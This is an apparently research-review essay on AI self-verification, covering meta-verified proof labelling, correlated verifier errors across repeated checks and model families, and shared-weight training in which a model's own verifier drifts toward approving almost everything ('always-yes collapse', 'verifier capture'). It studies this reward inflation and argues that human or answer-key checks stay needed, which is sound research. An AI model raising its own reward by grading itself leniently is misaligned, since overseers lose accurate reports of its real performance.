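As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and expert labelling became slower. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts a set of the verifier's analyses to work from, then automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm the problem. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label. If no reported problem is confirmed, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

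This is stricter than a majority vote on whether the proof is correct, because a few confirmed objections outweigh any number of approvals. It works well against flaws that the verifier catches only occasionally. A verifier that spots a flaw in 10% of its attempts has a 99.9% chance of spotting it at least once in 64 attempts. But if the verifier never spots the flaw, more attempts don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as perfect.

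The automatic procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks, but don't give the rate of agreement. That rate would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to do without experts for longer.

### Who graded the results

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made minor errors on the other. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four from China's 2024 olympiad, where it earned partial credit on a fifth.

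The model chose its own entries for these competitions. For each problem it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. DeepSeek's own verifier, with no human grader, scored the comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models on 91 in-house problems and a test of repeated self-correction on shortlisted Olympiad problems.

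The expert grades show that the model can find excellent proofs and recognise them. They are weaker evidence of how often it approves a bad proof, because it fell short of a full solution on only four of the 24 problems in the three competitions. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the rest the generator "typically" identified the real faults in its proofs.

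Model verifiers look weaker in Kong and colleagues' larger test, which contains 888 model-written proofs with expert labels. The best overall judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the family whose training includes scoring its own attempts. It rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.8% of all the invalid proofs for sound reasons. These figures are averages over single readings, not the result of 64 checks, and the proofs came from a variety of models.

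Repeated checking catches more invalid proofs but still misses some. Kong and colleagues required eight separate approvals from their own verifier before accepting a proof. On the 94 held-out proofs, this requirement raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

That verifier was trained on about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs by various models, along with some repaired proofs. It was not trained alongside a generator, yet it scored 82.1 on the benchmark's balanced measure, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. Joint training conveniently supplies realistic mistakes for training, but expert labels on other models' mistakes can also produce a strong verifier.

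### Learning from reference answers

Chen and colleagues found different evidence for training the two skills together, in that practice at judging made their models better at solving problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after four kinds of training, each lasting 1,000 steps.

| Model size (parameters) | Solving only | Judging only | Both in every step | Alternating |
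|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve problems. They also wrote much shorter solutions: at 7 billion parameters, the average length fell from 4,458 tokens to 1,152. Chen and colleagues think these models notice sooner when their reasoning has gone wrong. In a further test using partly finished solutions with planted mistakes, the model trained on judging recovered more often than the one trained on solving.

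Alternating between training on solving and training on judging beat training on solving alone at every model size, while mixing the two tasks in every step did not help the larger models. The differences are mostly one or two percentage points, so they are weak evidence about how best to organise joint training, but they suggest that learning to judge need not hinder learning to solve.

The labels used to train the verifier all came from reference answers. Chen and colleagues left out problems on which every attempt was wrong, because these offered little to learn from. This is sensible for training, but it means the verifier is not trained on problems the generator can't solve, which are the ones where a person would most want a warning.

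Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, make fuller use of reference solutions. A model that can't find the mistake in a plausible solution can often find it when it has a correct solution to compare. They use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem *x*, the attempt *y* and the reference solution *y\**, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. Training reduces

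$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\|\,V^{*}(\cdot\mid x,y,y^{*})\big),$$

where *D* measures the difference between the student's distribution of possible responses and the teacher's. A second reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the student works without the reference solution.

The generator and verifier both began as Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. In the main test, the verifier commented on an attempt and the generator revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that the generator alone solved less than a fifth of the time, the generator reached 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions that it had never solved in the initial trials, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with a trained one.

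The trained verifier also gave better grounds for trusting an answer. Without training, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy did not improve. Wu and Raghunathan compared verifiers at points where they had accepted the same share of solutions, and found that the proportion of accepted solutions that were correct was about three to five times as high with the trained verifier. That proportion is close to what a person relying on the verdict would want to know, but the researchers needed the correct answers to measure it.

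A verifier can be useful even when it is smaller than its generator. With the same training, a 4-billion-parameter verifier raised the 8-billion-parameter generator's accuracy to 26.4%, almost as high as the larger verifier did. This strengthens the argument from cost but weakens the claim that a verifier needs the generator's weights to identify its mistakes.

In a second stage, Wu and Raghunathan froze the verifier and trained the generator to use its comments. The generator's first attempts also improved, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems, even with no verifier present at the test. Their verifier only gave advice, and the reward came from comparing the final answer with the known one. The frozen verifier that did damage in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* helped decide which answers earned a reward. A verifier that falls behind the generator is probably less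 dangerous when the reward is based on an answer key.

They also tried this second stage without reference solutions, with the generator commenting on its own work. After 20 rounds, accuracy averaged over the two groups of problems was 39.4%, compared with 43.3% with the trained verifier and 30.4% before this stage. Much of the gain remained without reference solutions, but the reward still came from the known final answers.

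Meta-verification may not be a simple way to improve verifiers. Wu and Raghunathan tried to reproduce its benefit, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to grade the verifier's comments because they had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier. Their version had little effect. This may be because the two meta-verifiers differ in quality, or because the method depends on DeepSeek's expert grades.

### From mathematics to safety

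Based on results like these, United Nations University's *Inside DeepSeek’s End-of-Year AI Breakthrough* predicts that self-verification will allow AI systems to validate their own work, "reducing the need for human oversight". Shao and colleagues make the narrower claim that self-verifiable mathematical reasoning is "a feasible research direction" that may help build more capable mathematical systems, and they write that much work remains.

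The other researchers are also cautious. Chen and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, and leave open whether the benefits extend to larger models or to other tasks such as planning. They add that stronger self-verification raises new questions about how to evaluate, monitor and govern models in high-stakes uses. Wu and Raghunathan claim large gains on hard mathematics and science problems, but list larger models, code and open-ended reasoning as open questions. Trębacz and colleagues, whose reviewer is already widely used, present it as one of several layers of defence.

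Better proofs are weak evidence that less oversight is needed. Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, so expert scores give the verifier a stable target. People disagree much more about whether a medical recommendation is too risky or whether an agent has exceeded its instructions. A developer can write a rubric for such cases and train a model to apply it, but the model also learns the rubric's gaps.

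A proof also contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it. An overseer who reads each step carefully doesn't need to know where the generator found the idea. The overseer does need to know the source of the story copied from an obscure book, and neither more practice at judging nor a meta-verifier would reveal the copying.

These experiments also relied on people or answer keys for both training and evaluation. Experts scored DeepSeekMath-V2's first training proofs and graded its competition entries. Chen and colleagues used reference answers for both purposes, as did Wu and Raghunathan. Without the graders, nobody would have known whether the Putnam proofs, which the model had approved 64 times, deserved 118 points or far fewer.

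The results support letting a self-verifier do much of the routine checking on tasks with a clear standard, especially when the alternative is no check at all. Removing people from the final check would require measuring the verifier's false-accept rate on the current generator's outputs. On a task with no answer key, someone outside the training loop would have to grade a sample of approved outputs, and repeat this as the generator and verifier change.

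## Errors that generator and verifier share

A verifier can reject 90% of wrong answers and still approve the same few mistakes every time. If the generator tends to make those mistakes, checking again will not remove them. The verifier's average accuracy reflects how many wrong answers get through, but it doesn't show whether the same ones would get through again.

### What repeated checks can remove

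Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A verifier approves all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so 99% of its verdicts are correct. If repeated checks are independent, an average of 10 wrong answers pass one check, 1 passes two, and 0.1 pass three.

Now suppose eight of the 100 wrong answers rest on a misconception the verifier shares with the generator, so it always approves them. If it approves each of the other 92 about 2% of the time, its average false-accept rate is still 10%. In both cases, the verifier approves an average of ten wrong answers in the first round of checking, but the results differ in later rounds.

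| Checks passed | Wrong answers left if checks are independent | Wrong answers left if the verifier always approves eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 8.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 8.001 |

When the verifier has this blind spot, eight of the ten wrong answers that reach the second check are ones it always approves. The second check therefore passes about 80% of the wrong answers it receives, although the verifier hasn't changed.

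To put this generally, let *a* be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. If *a* varies from answer to answer, and repeated verdicts on the same answer are otherwise independent, then

$$P(\text{a wrong answer passes } k \text{ checks})=\mathbb{E}[a^k].$$

The average false-accept rate, E[*a*], covers only the first check, where *a* is the chance that the verifier accepts a given wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that pass *k* checks is E[*a*<sup>k</sup>]. If *a* is the same for every wrong answer, this share equals E[*a*]<sup>k</sup> and shrinks quickly as *k* grows. If *a* varies, the share shrinks more slowly, because each check mostly removes the errors that are easy to catch and leaves the ones the verifier accepts most often.

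*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* uses this formula to derive a ceiling on what repeated checks can achieve. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before any checking, and *s* the share of wrong answers that the verifier always approves. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers among those that pass cannot rise above

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)s}.$$

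In the example, *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.08, so the ceiling is 99.1%. On harder problems, where only 10% of the generator's answers are right, the same blind spot lowers the ceiling to 58%. If the checks were independent, each one would multiply the odds of a right answer by 10. With the blind spot, any number of checks can multiply those odds by at most 12.5 in total, and most of that gain comes from the first check.

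Repeated checks can help less than expected even if the verifier has no complete blind spot. The table below gives the paper's calculations for a generator that is right half the time and a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. In the "correlated" columns, two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. In the last column, the verifier also rejects 33% of right answers on average.

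| Checks passed | Right answers among those accepted, independent checks | Correlated checks | Correlated checks that also reject right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 75.1% |

After five checks, about one accepted answer in 21 is wrong, but someone who assumed independence would expect about one in 400. The last column falls after five checks, reaching 62.3% by 20 checks. By then the remaining wrong answers nearly always pass, while each further check still rejects some right ones.

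These figures come from assumed distributions of *a*, and the paper tests its methods only on simulated data. It also explains how to measure the problem on a real verifier. Two verdicts on each of a set of known wrong answers are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding the ceiling takes many more verdicts per answer. In one simulation, five verdicts per answer could barely distinguish a verifier that always approved a tenth of the wrong answers from one that approved the same tenth 97% of the time, but 50 made the difference clear.

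Real verdicts show the same pattern on some tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed published verdicts from eight language models that judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made unrelated errors at the same average rate, that share would have been about 15%.

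Iyengar then compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls, and found that the benefit of voting depended on the task. On MATH-500, voting raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones, and the share of problems on which the system submitted a right answer changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter. It raised the share of right submissions by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

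### Independently written programs

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986, in the experiment Ghanem recounts. Programmers at two universities, who did not communicate with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and found that different versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake,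 particularly in geometry.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding tools with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a preliminary test of 200 cases. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program.

Of the 48 programs, 27 made no errors. The others often failed together. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages (55%), 87 of 158 pairs written with different coding tools (55%), and 34 of 52 pairs written with the same tool (65%). Changing the tool therefore helped a little.

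Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. Models from different companies made this mistake in programs written in different languages.

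Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted how often at least two programs in a group failed on the same input.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Majority voting among three programs cut average failures by about two thirds, but a single bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs could always outvote it. The 95th percentile barely moved, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. A second opinion therefore helps most with errors that only one program makes. The experiment used one specification and one program per combination of tool, model and language, so these figures may not hold for other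 software.

### Models judging their own mistakes

The *Verification Mirage* experiment measured how much more readily models accept their own errors than other models' errors. Six open models gave 20,394 wrong answers to five sets of questions about medical images. They then judged their own and one another's wrong answers, producing 122,364 verdicts.

The researchers adjusted for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how plausible each generator's mistakes are. After this adjustment, the odds that a model would accept its own wrong answers were 2.32 to 8.53 times the odds that it would accept other models' wrong answers. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

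To test whether models simply favor their own answers, right or wrong, the researchers had the six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. Models favored their own right answers, but on average they favored their own wrong answers by 7.1 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The difference was 26 points for Gemma-4, while two of the six models favored their own right answers slightly more. A general preference for their own answers therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

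Hiding the models' earlier wrong answers from them did not solve the problem. When they answered the questions again, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In another test, the models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the verifier had accepted them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

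Changing how the model checked its answers helped more than asking it for another general judgement. The researchers had the model find a rival answer, turn the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, and answer that question without seeing either candidate. The model then decided which candidate its observation supported. It still accepted 39.5% of wrong answers this way, compared with 58.9% under the best alternative tested. A model can thus catch more of its own errors if it has to gather specific evidence.

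These are small models answering medical questions, and the researchers found lower false-accept rates on ordinary images. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) tested two newer models on a task with exact answers. Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, then chose one using its own judgement. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash's achieved 43%.

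Jain also had each model select from the other's solutions. The stronger model did 3.5 percentage points better than the generator's own selection, while the weaker one did 2.3 points worse. With 86 problems, these are differences of about three and two problems. They are too small to establish a general rule, but they illustrate how an outside verifier may share fewer of the generator's errors and still do worse because it is weaker at mathematics.

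### Checking within and across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares models checking their own work, the work of other models in the same family, and the work of models in other families. The study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks, ranging from mathematics and Sudoku to general knowledge. It counted base models and their further-trained versions as separate families.

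Lu and colleagues' main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example with 1,000 answers, the share rises from 90% to 98.9% (900 out of 910), a gain of 8.9 percentage points. Verifier gain estimates how much a system improves if it keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. They tried this with 144 pairs of models, and the measure predicted the improvement better as they allowed more attempts.

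Verifier gain was smallest for self-verification and largest when the verifier and solver came from different model families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Their higher overall accuracy therefore hides a worse result on the errors that matter for self-verification. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

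To look for a cause, the researchers measured how closely the text of different models' solutions matched. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions were more similar to their own. This correlation doesn't prove that the similarity itself leads verifiers to accept wrong answers, since similar models may also lack the same knowledge.

Another explanation is that some models check their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that this leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. In terms of E[*a*<sup>k</sup>], a self-verifier may in effect be making the second check, so most of the errors that reach it are ones the model has already missed once.

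Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Someone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but checking an obscure fact usually requires knowing it. If the model hasn't learned the fact, asking it again adds no information.

Differences in generator strength weaken the comparison across families. When a strong model checks other families' answers, the models that wrote them are often weaker than it is, so part of its larger gain over self-checking may come from errors that are easier to find.

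Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, show how large that effect can be. They had 15 models check one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. To compare generators fairly, they measured how often the models rejected wrong answers, using only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong.

Stronger generators made errors that were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so shared ancestry may explain some of this drop. But Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips. Stronger models were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently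 from that mistake.

A larger verifier didn't necessarily solve this. GPT-4o was generally a better verifier than the small Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank when they checked answers from strong generators. A developer who switches to a better generator may therefore get fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them. For example, if a generator's error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the verifier's rejection rate for wrong answers falls from 68% to 17%, undetected errors rise from 64 to 83 per 1,000 answers.

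Verifiers that share no weights with the generator can also miss more errors as generators improve. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the standard tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, using a larger set of tests to identify the wrong programs. The rate rose from 1.5% for the early model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Self-preference cannot explain the rise because the tests were fixed, so it reflects subtler errors. A falling rejection rate alone is therefore not evidence that a generator and verifier share errors.

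Resetting the passing score for each generator can sometimes help. Iyengar also tested 19 reward models, which score answers, on mathematics solutions by a smaller and a larger Llama model. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. With the passing score reset for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did. Much of the apparent decline in the reward models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from their giving the larger model higher scores in general.

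### Different models also share errors

Supporters of self-verification can reply that outside models have blind spots too, often the same ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* summarises two studies from 2025 that support this reply. Kim and colleagues found that models often agree on wrong answers, especially when they come from the same family. Goel and colleagues found that a weaker model is less useful for supervising a stronger one when their outputs are more similar. Both studies found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable. Kohli (2026) later found that a panel of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

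*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tests how much it helps to pair models from different families. Fifteen open models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, judged the same factual and textual claims. For this comparison, the paper uses probes, simple classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. It counts how often two models both accepted a false claim.

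If the models accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, the correlation was again lower across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families.

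The formula shows why such a clear drop in correlation has so little effect. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 9.8% of them, and with a correlation of 0.26, about 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one of the models accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept about 8.1%. A slightly more accurate verifier can therefore reduce shared errors as much as one from a different family.

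Individual pairs varied far more than these averages. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset. Measuring how often a specific pair shares errors is therefore a better way to choose a verifier than going by its developer.

This doesn't contradict the *Verification Mirage* result, because the two experiments made different comparisons. One compared a model's verdicts on its own errors with its verdicts on other models' errors, while the other compared pairs of different models. Together they suggest that switching to any other model may help more than also choosing one from a different family, although Lu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for different families. The models in the second experiment judged prepared claims rather than each other's answers, and the researchers note that errors may be more correlated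 when one model judges another's answers.

Some tasks are too hard for nearly every model. Iyengar examined 175 AI systems that had attempted the same 500 software problems and found 26 problems that none of them had solved. In mathematics, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. If their failures had been independent, using both models would have raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, but it rose by only 1.6. These figures concern solving problems, not checking answers, but a verifier that tries to solve a problem as part of its check will face the same difficulty.

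An outside overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, if two models both accept that 5 is less than 8 and that 5 is greater than 8, they share an error. Using such pairs of statements on three of the datasets, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* showed that at least 2% to 11% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. The true figures were 8% to 37%. The test misses cases in which both models consistently choose the wrong statement, so passing it doesn't show that two models share no errors.

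An outside model is therefore more independent than a self-verifier, but not fully independent. A model is especially likely to accept its own mistakes, and another model usually catches some of them. But the second model may be weaker, and it may have learned the same misconception from similar training data. Human experts, test suites and proof checkers provide evidence from sources less like the original model, though they also miss errors, as the HumanEval tests did.

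### What these experiments leave open about joint training

None of these studies trained a generator and a verifier together. *Verification Mirage*, Lu and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues prompted existing models to check answers, and Jain had existing models choose between solutions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* trained probes on labeled claims but left the models unchanged. Iyengar used published results from judges, reward models and tests. Ron and colleagues studied programs written by existing coding agents and did not use a model as a verifier.

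The measurements therefore roughly describe a self-verifier before joint training, which could leave it sharing more or fewer errors with the generator. Answer keys and reference solutions, such as those Wu and Raghunathan used, make it possible to penalise the verifier during training for approving the generator's most common mistakes. Votes among the model's own answers don't provide this correction.

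Lu and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families with versions that had received further training in reasoning. Average problem-solving accuracy rose by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. In both families, however, the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, while they became more useful for checking answers from other model families. The training was not designed to improve verification, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if models were rewarded separately for their verdicts.

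A direct test would repeat the *Verification Mirage* comparison before and after joint training, on problems not used in that training. Researchers would measure how often the verifier accepts the generator's wrong answers and how often it accepts comparable wrong answers from other models, checking each answer several times. If the first rate fell toward the second and few wrong answers passed every check, joint training would have reduced the shared errors. If average accuracy rose but the same wrong answers kept passing, the training would have removed mainly errors that a second check could have caught.

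## What happens when one training update changes both generator and verifier

A generator and a verifier can share errors before joint training begins. If they also share weights, every update that changes the answers can change the verdicts too, so the standard for judging answers may change during training.

### Two ways for the reward to rise

Let π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer *y* to problem *x*, and let *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the score the same model gives that answer. Training tries to raise the average score,

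$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The weights affect both which answers the model gives and how it scores them. The gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the average score fastest, therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{answers change}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{verifier changes}}.$$

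The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely while the scores stay fixed. The second raises the scores of the answers the model already gives. If the verifier has its own weights, *R* does not depend on θ and the second term is zero.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it approves 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If approval earns 1 and rejection 0, the average reward is 0.625. Raising the share of right answers to 60% would raise the reward to 0.69. Approving 43% of the wrong answers instead of 30% would also raise it to 0.69, without improving any answers. Dash and colleagues point out that the training objective does not favor the real improvement over the inflated score.

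A lenient verifier can also stop the generator from learning. Group relative policy optimization trains the generator on differences between attempts' rewards, so once the verifier approves every attempt, the generator gets no information about which were better.

### Why blocking the second term is not enough

Developers can remove the second term by treating each score as a fixed number when they calculate the update. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, explain why this does not keep a shared verifier still. Let *g* be the update direction calculated from the first term alone, and η the size of the step. The verifier uses the updated weights too, so its score for any given answer changes by about

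$$R_{\theta+\eta g}(x,y)-R_\theta(x,y)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\cdot g.$$

A training update leaves the verifier's score unchanged only if the update has no component in the direction that affects the score. There is no reason to expect this when the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts.

Blocking the second term removes the direct push toward higher scores, but the update could still have the side effect of making the verifier more lenient, stricter, or worse at telling good answers from bad. Any shared update can change the scores, so Chen and Pan count a change as damage only if the verifier loses its ability to rank good outputs above bad ones.

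Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, try to limit how much the generator's updates change the verifier. They use a small set of test cases to find the weight changes that would most affect the model's verdicts, then suppress those components of each update. They report that this makes training more robust to corrupted rewards and keeps the benefits of self-rewarding when the rewards are not corrupted. The method would not correct mistakes the verifier already makes.

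### A verifier that approved almost everything

Dash and colleagues at Cohere tested shared weights on instruction following. An instruction might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Cohere's Command R7B wrote responses and then answered the checklist questions about them, and its reward depended on how many items it judged satisfied. Software can check these instructions exactly, but the researchers kept its results out of the reward and used them to measure real performance.

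Command R7B initially scored 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. After 400 steps of training on its own verdicts with no safeguards, it scored 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the verifier approves nearly every item, whatever the response contains.

They then added three safeguards:

- Repeated votes: the verifier answers each checklist question several times, which reduces the effect of a single stray verdict.
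- Training on labelled verdicts: the model also practises verification on a fixed set of examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses. Votes supply the labels for the recent responses. With eight votes, six or more approvals mark an item as satisfied and three or fewer mark it as failed, while items with four or five drop out.
- A penalty on approval: when a response falls short on any part of its checklist, training lowers the approval rate for every item in it that received at least one "yes".

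The penalty can also discourage deserved approvals, so it needs to be set carefully. With three votes per item and only the fixed examples as labels, the model reached 74.8% under a strong penalty and 75.6% under a weaker one. Adding its recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%.

| Verifier during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
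| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Shared weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Shared weights, all three safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, an outside model | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a larger outside model | 200 | 84.0% |
| Exact software checks | 200 | 87.2% |

The outside verifiers trained for twice as many steps as the stabilised self-verifier, which may explain part of their lead of five to seven points. By step 500 they had reached 84.2% and 85.0%. It is also unclear whether the safeguards last, because the stabilised runs ended at step 100, whereas the model without safeguards was well below its starting score at step 400.

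The fixed copy of the starting model avoided the collapse but produced no improvement. It used one vote per item while the best stabilised run used eight, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the result suggests that much of the stabilised model's gain came from the labelled examples and the penalty, and little from the model's original judgement.

### Exploiting a fixed verifier and altering a shared one

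Chen and Pan studied models that both draw images and answer questions about them. Such a model can score its own image by how strongly it favors "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt. They looked for verifier capture, in which the model's own score rises while externally measured quality falls.

The main experiment used Scale-RAE, a model with about 3.9 billion parameters, and had four conditions. In two, the verifier judged whether the image matched the prompt, using either the weights being trained (shared) or the original weights (frozen). Two control conditions repeated the shared and frozen arrangements but used a score based on how well the model could remove noise added to its image. All four trained the same parts of the generator and blocked the second term of the gradient. Within each pair, the only difference was which weights the verifier used.

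After 2,000 steps, the generator with the frozen prompt-matching verifier had lost 7.6 points on GenEval and 3.0 on DPG-Bench, two benchmarks that test whether images match their prompts. With the shared verifier, it had lost 9.4 and 3.9 points. The noise-removal conditions changed GenEval scores by at most 0.3 points, so training on a self-generated score does not always cause this damage.

The bad images got details of their prompts wrong. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, most raters found the original model's image more faithful than the shared-verifier model's on 78 prompts and less faithful on 18. Compared with the frozen-verifier model's, the original's image was rated more faithful on 70 prompts and less faithful on 24. The raters showed no clear preference on visual quality,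 so someone checking only visual quality would probably have missed the problem.

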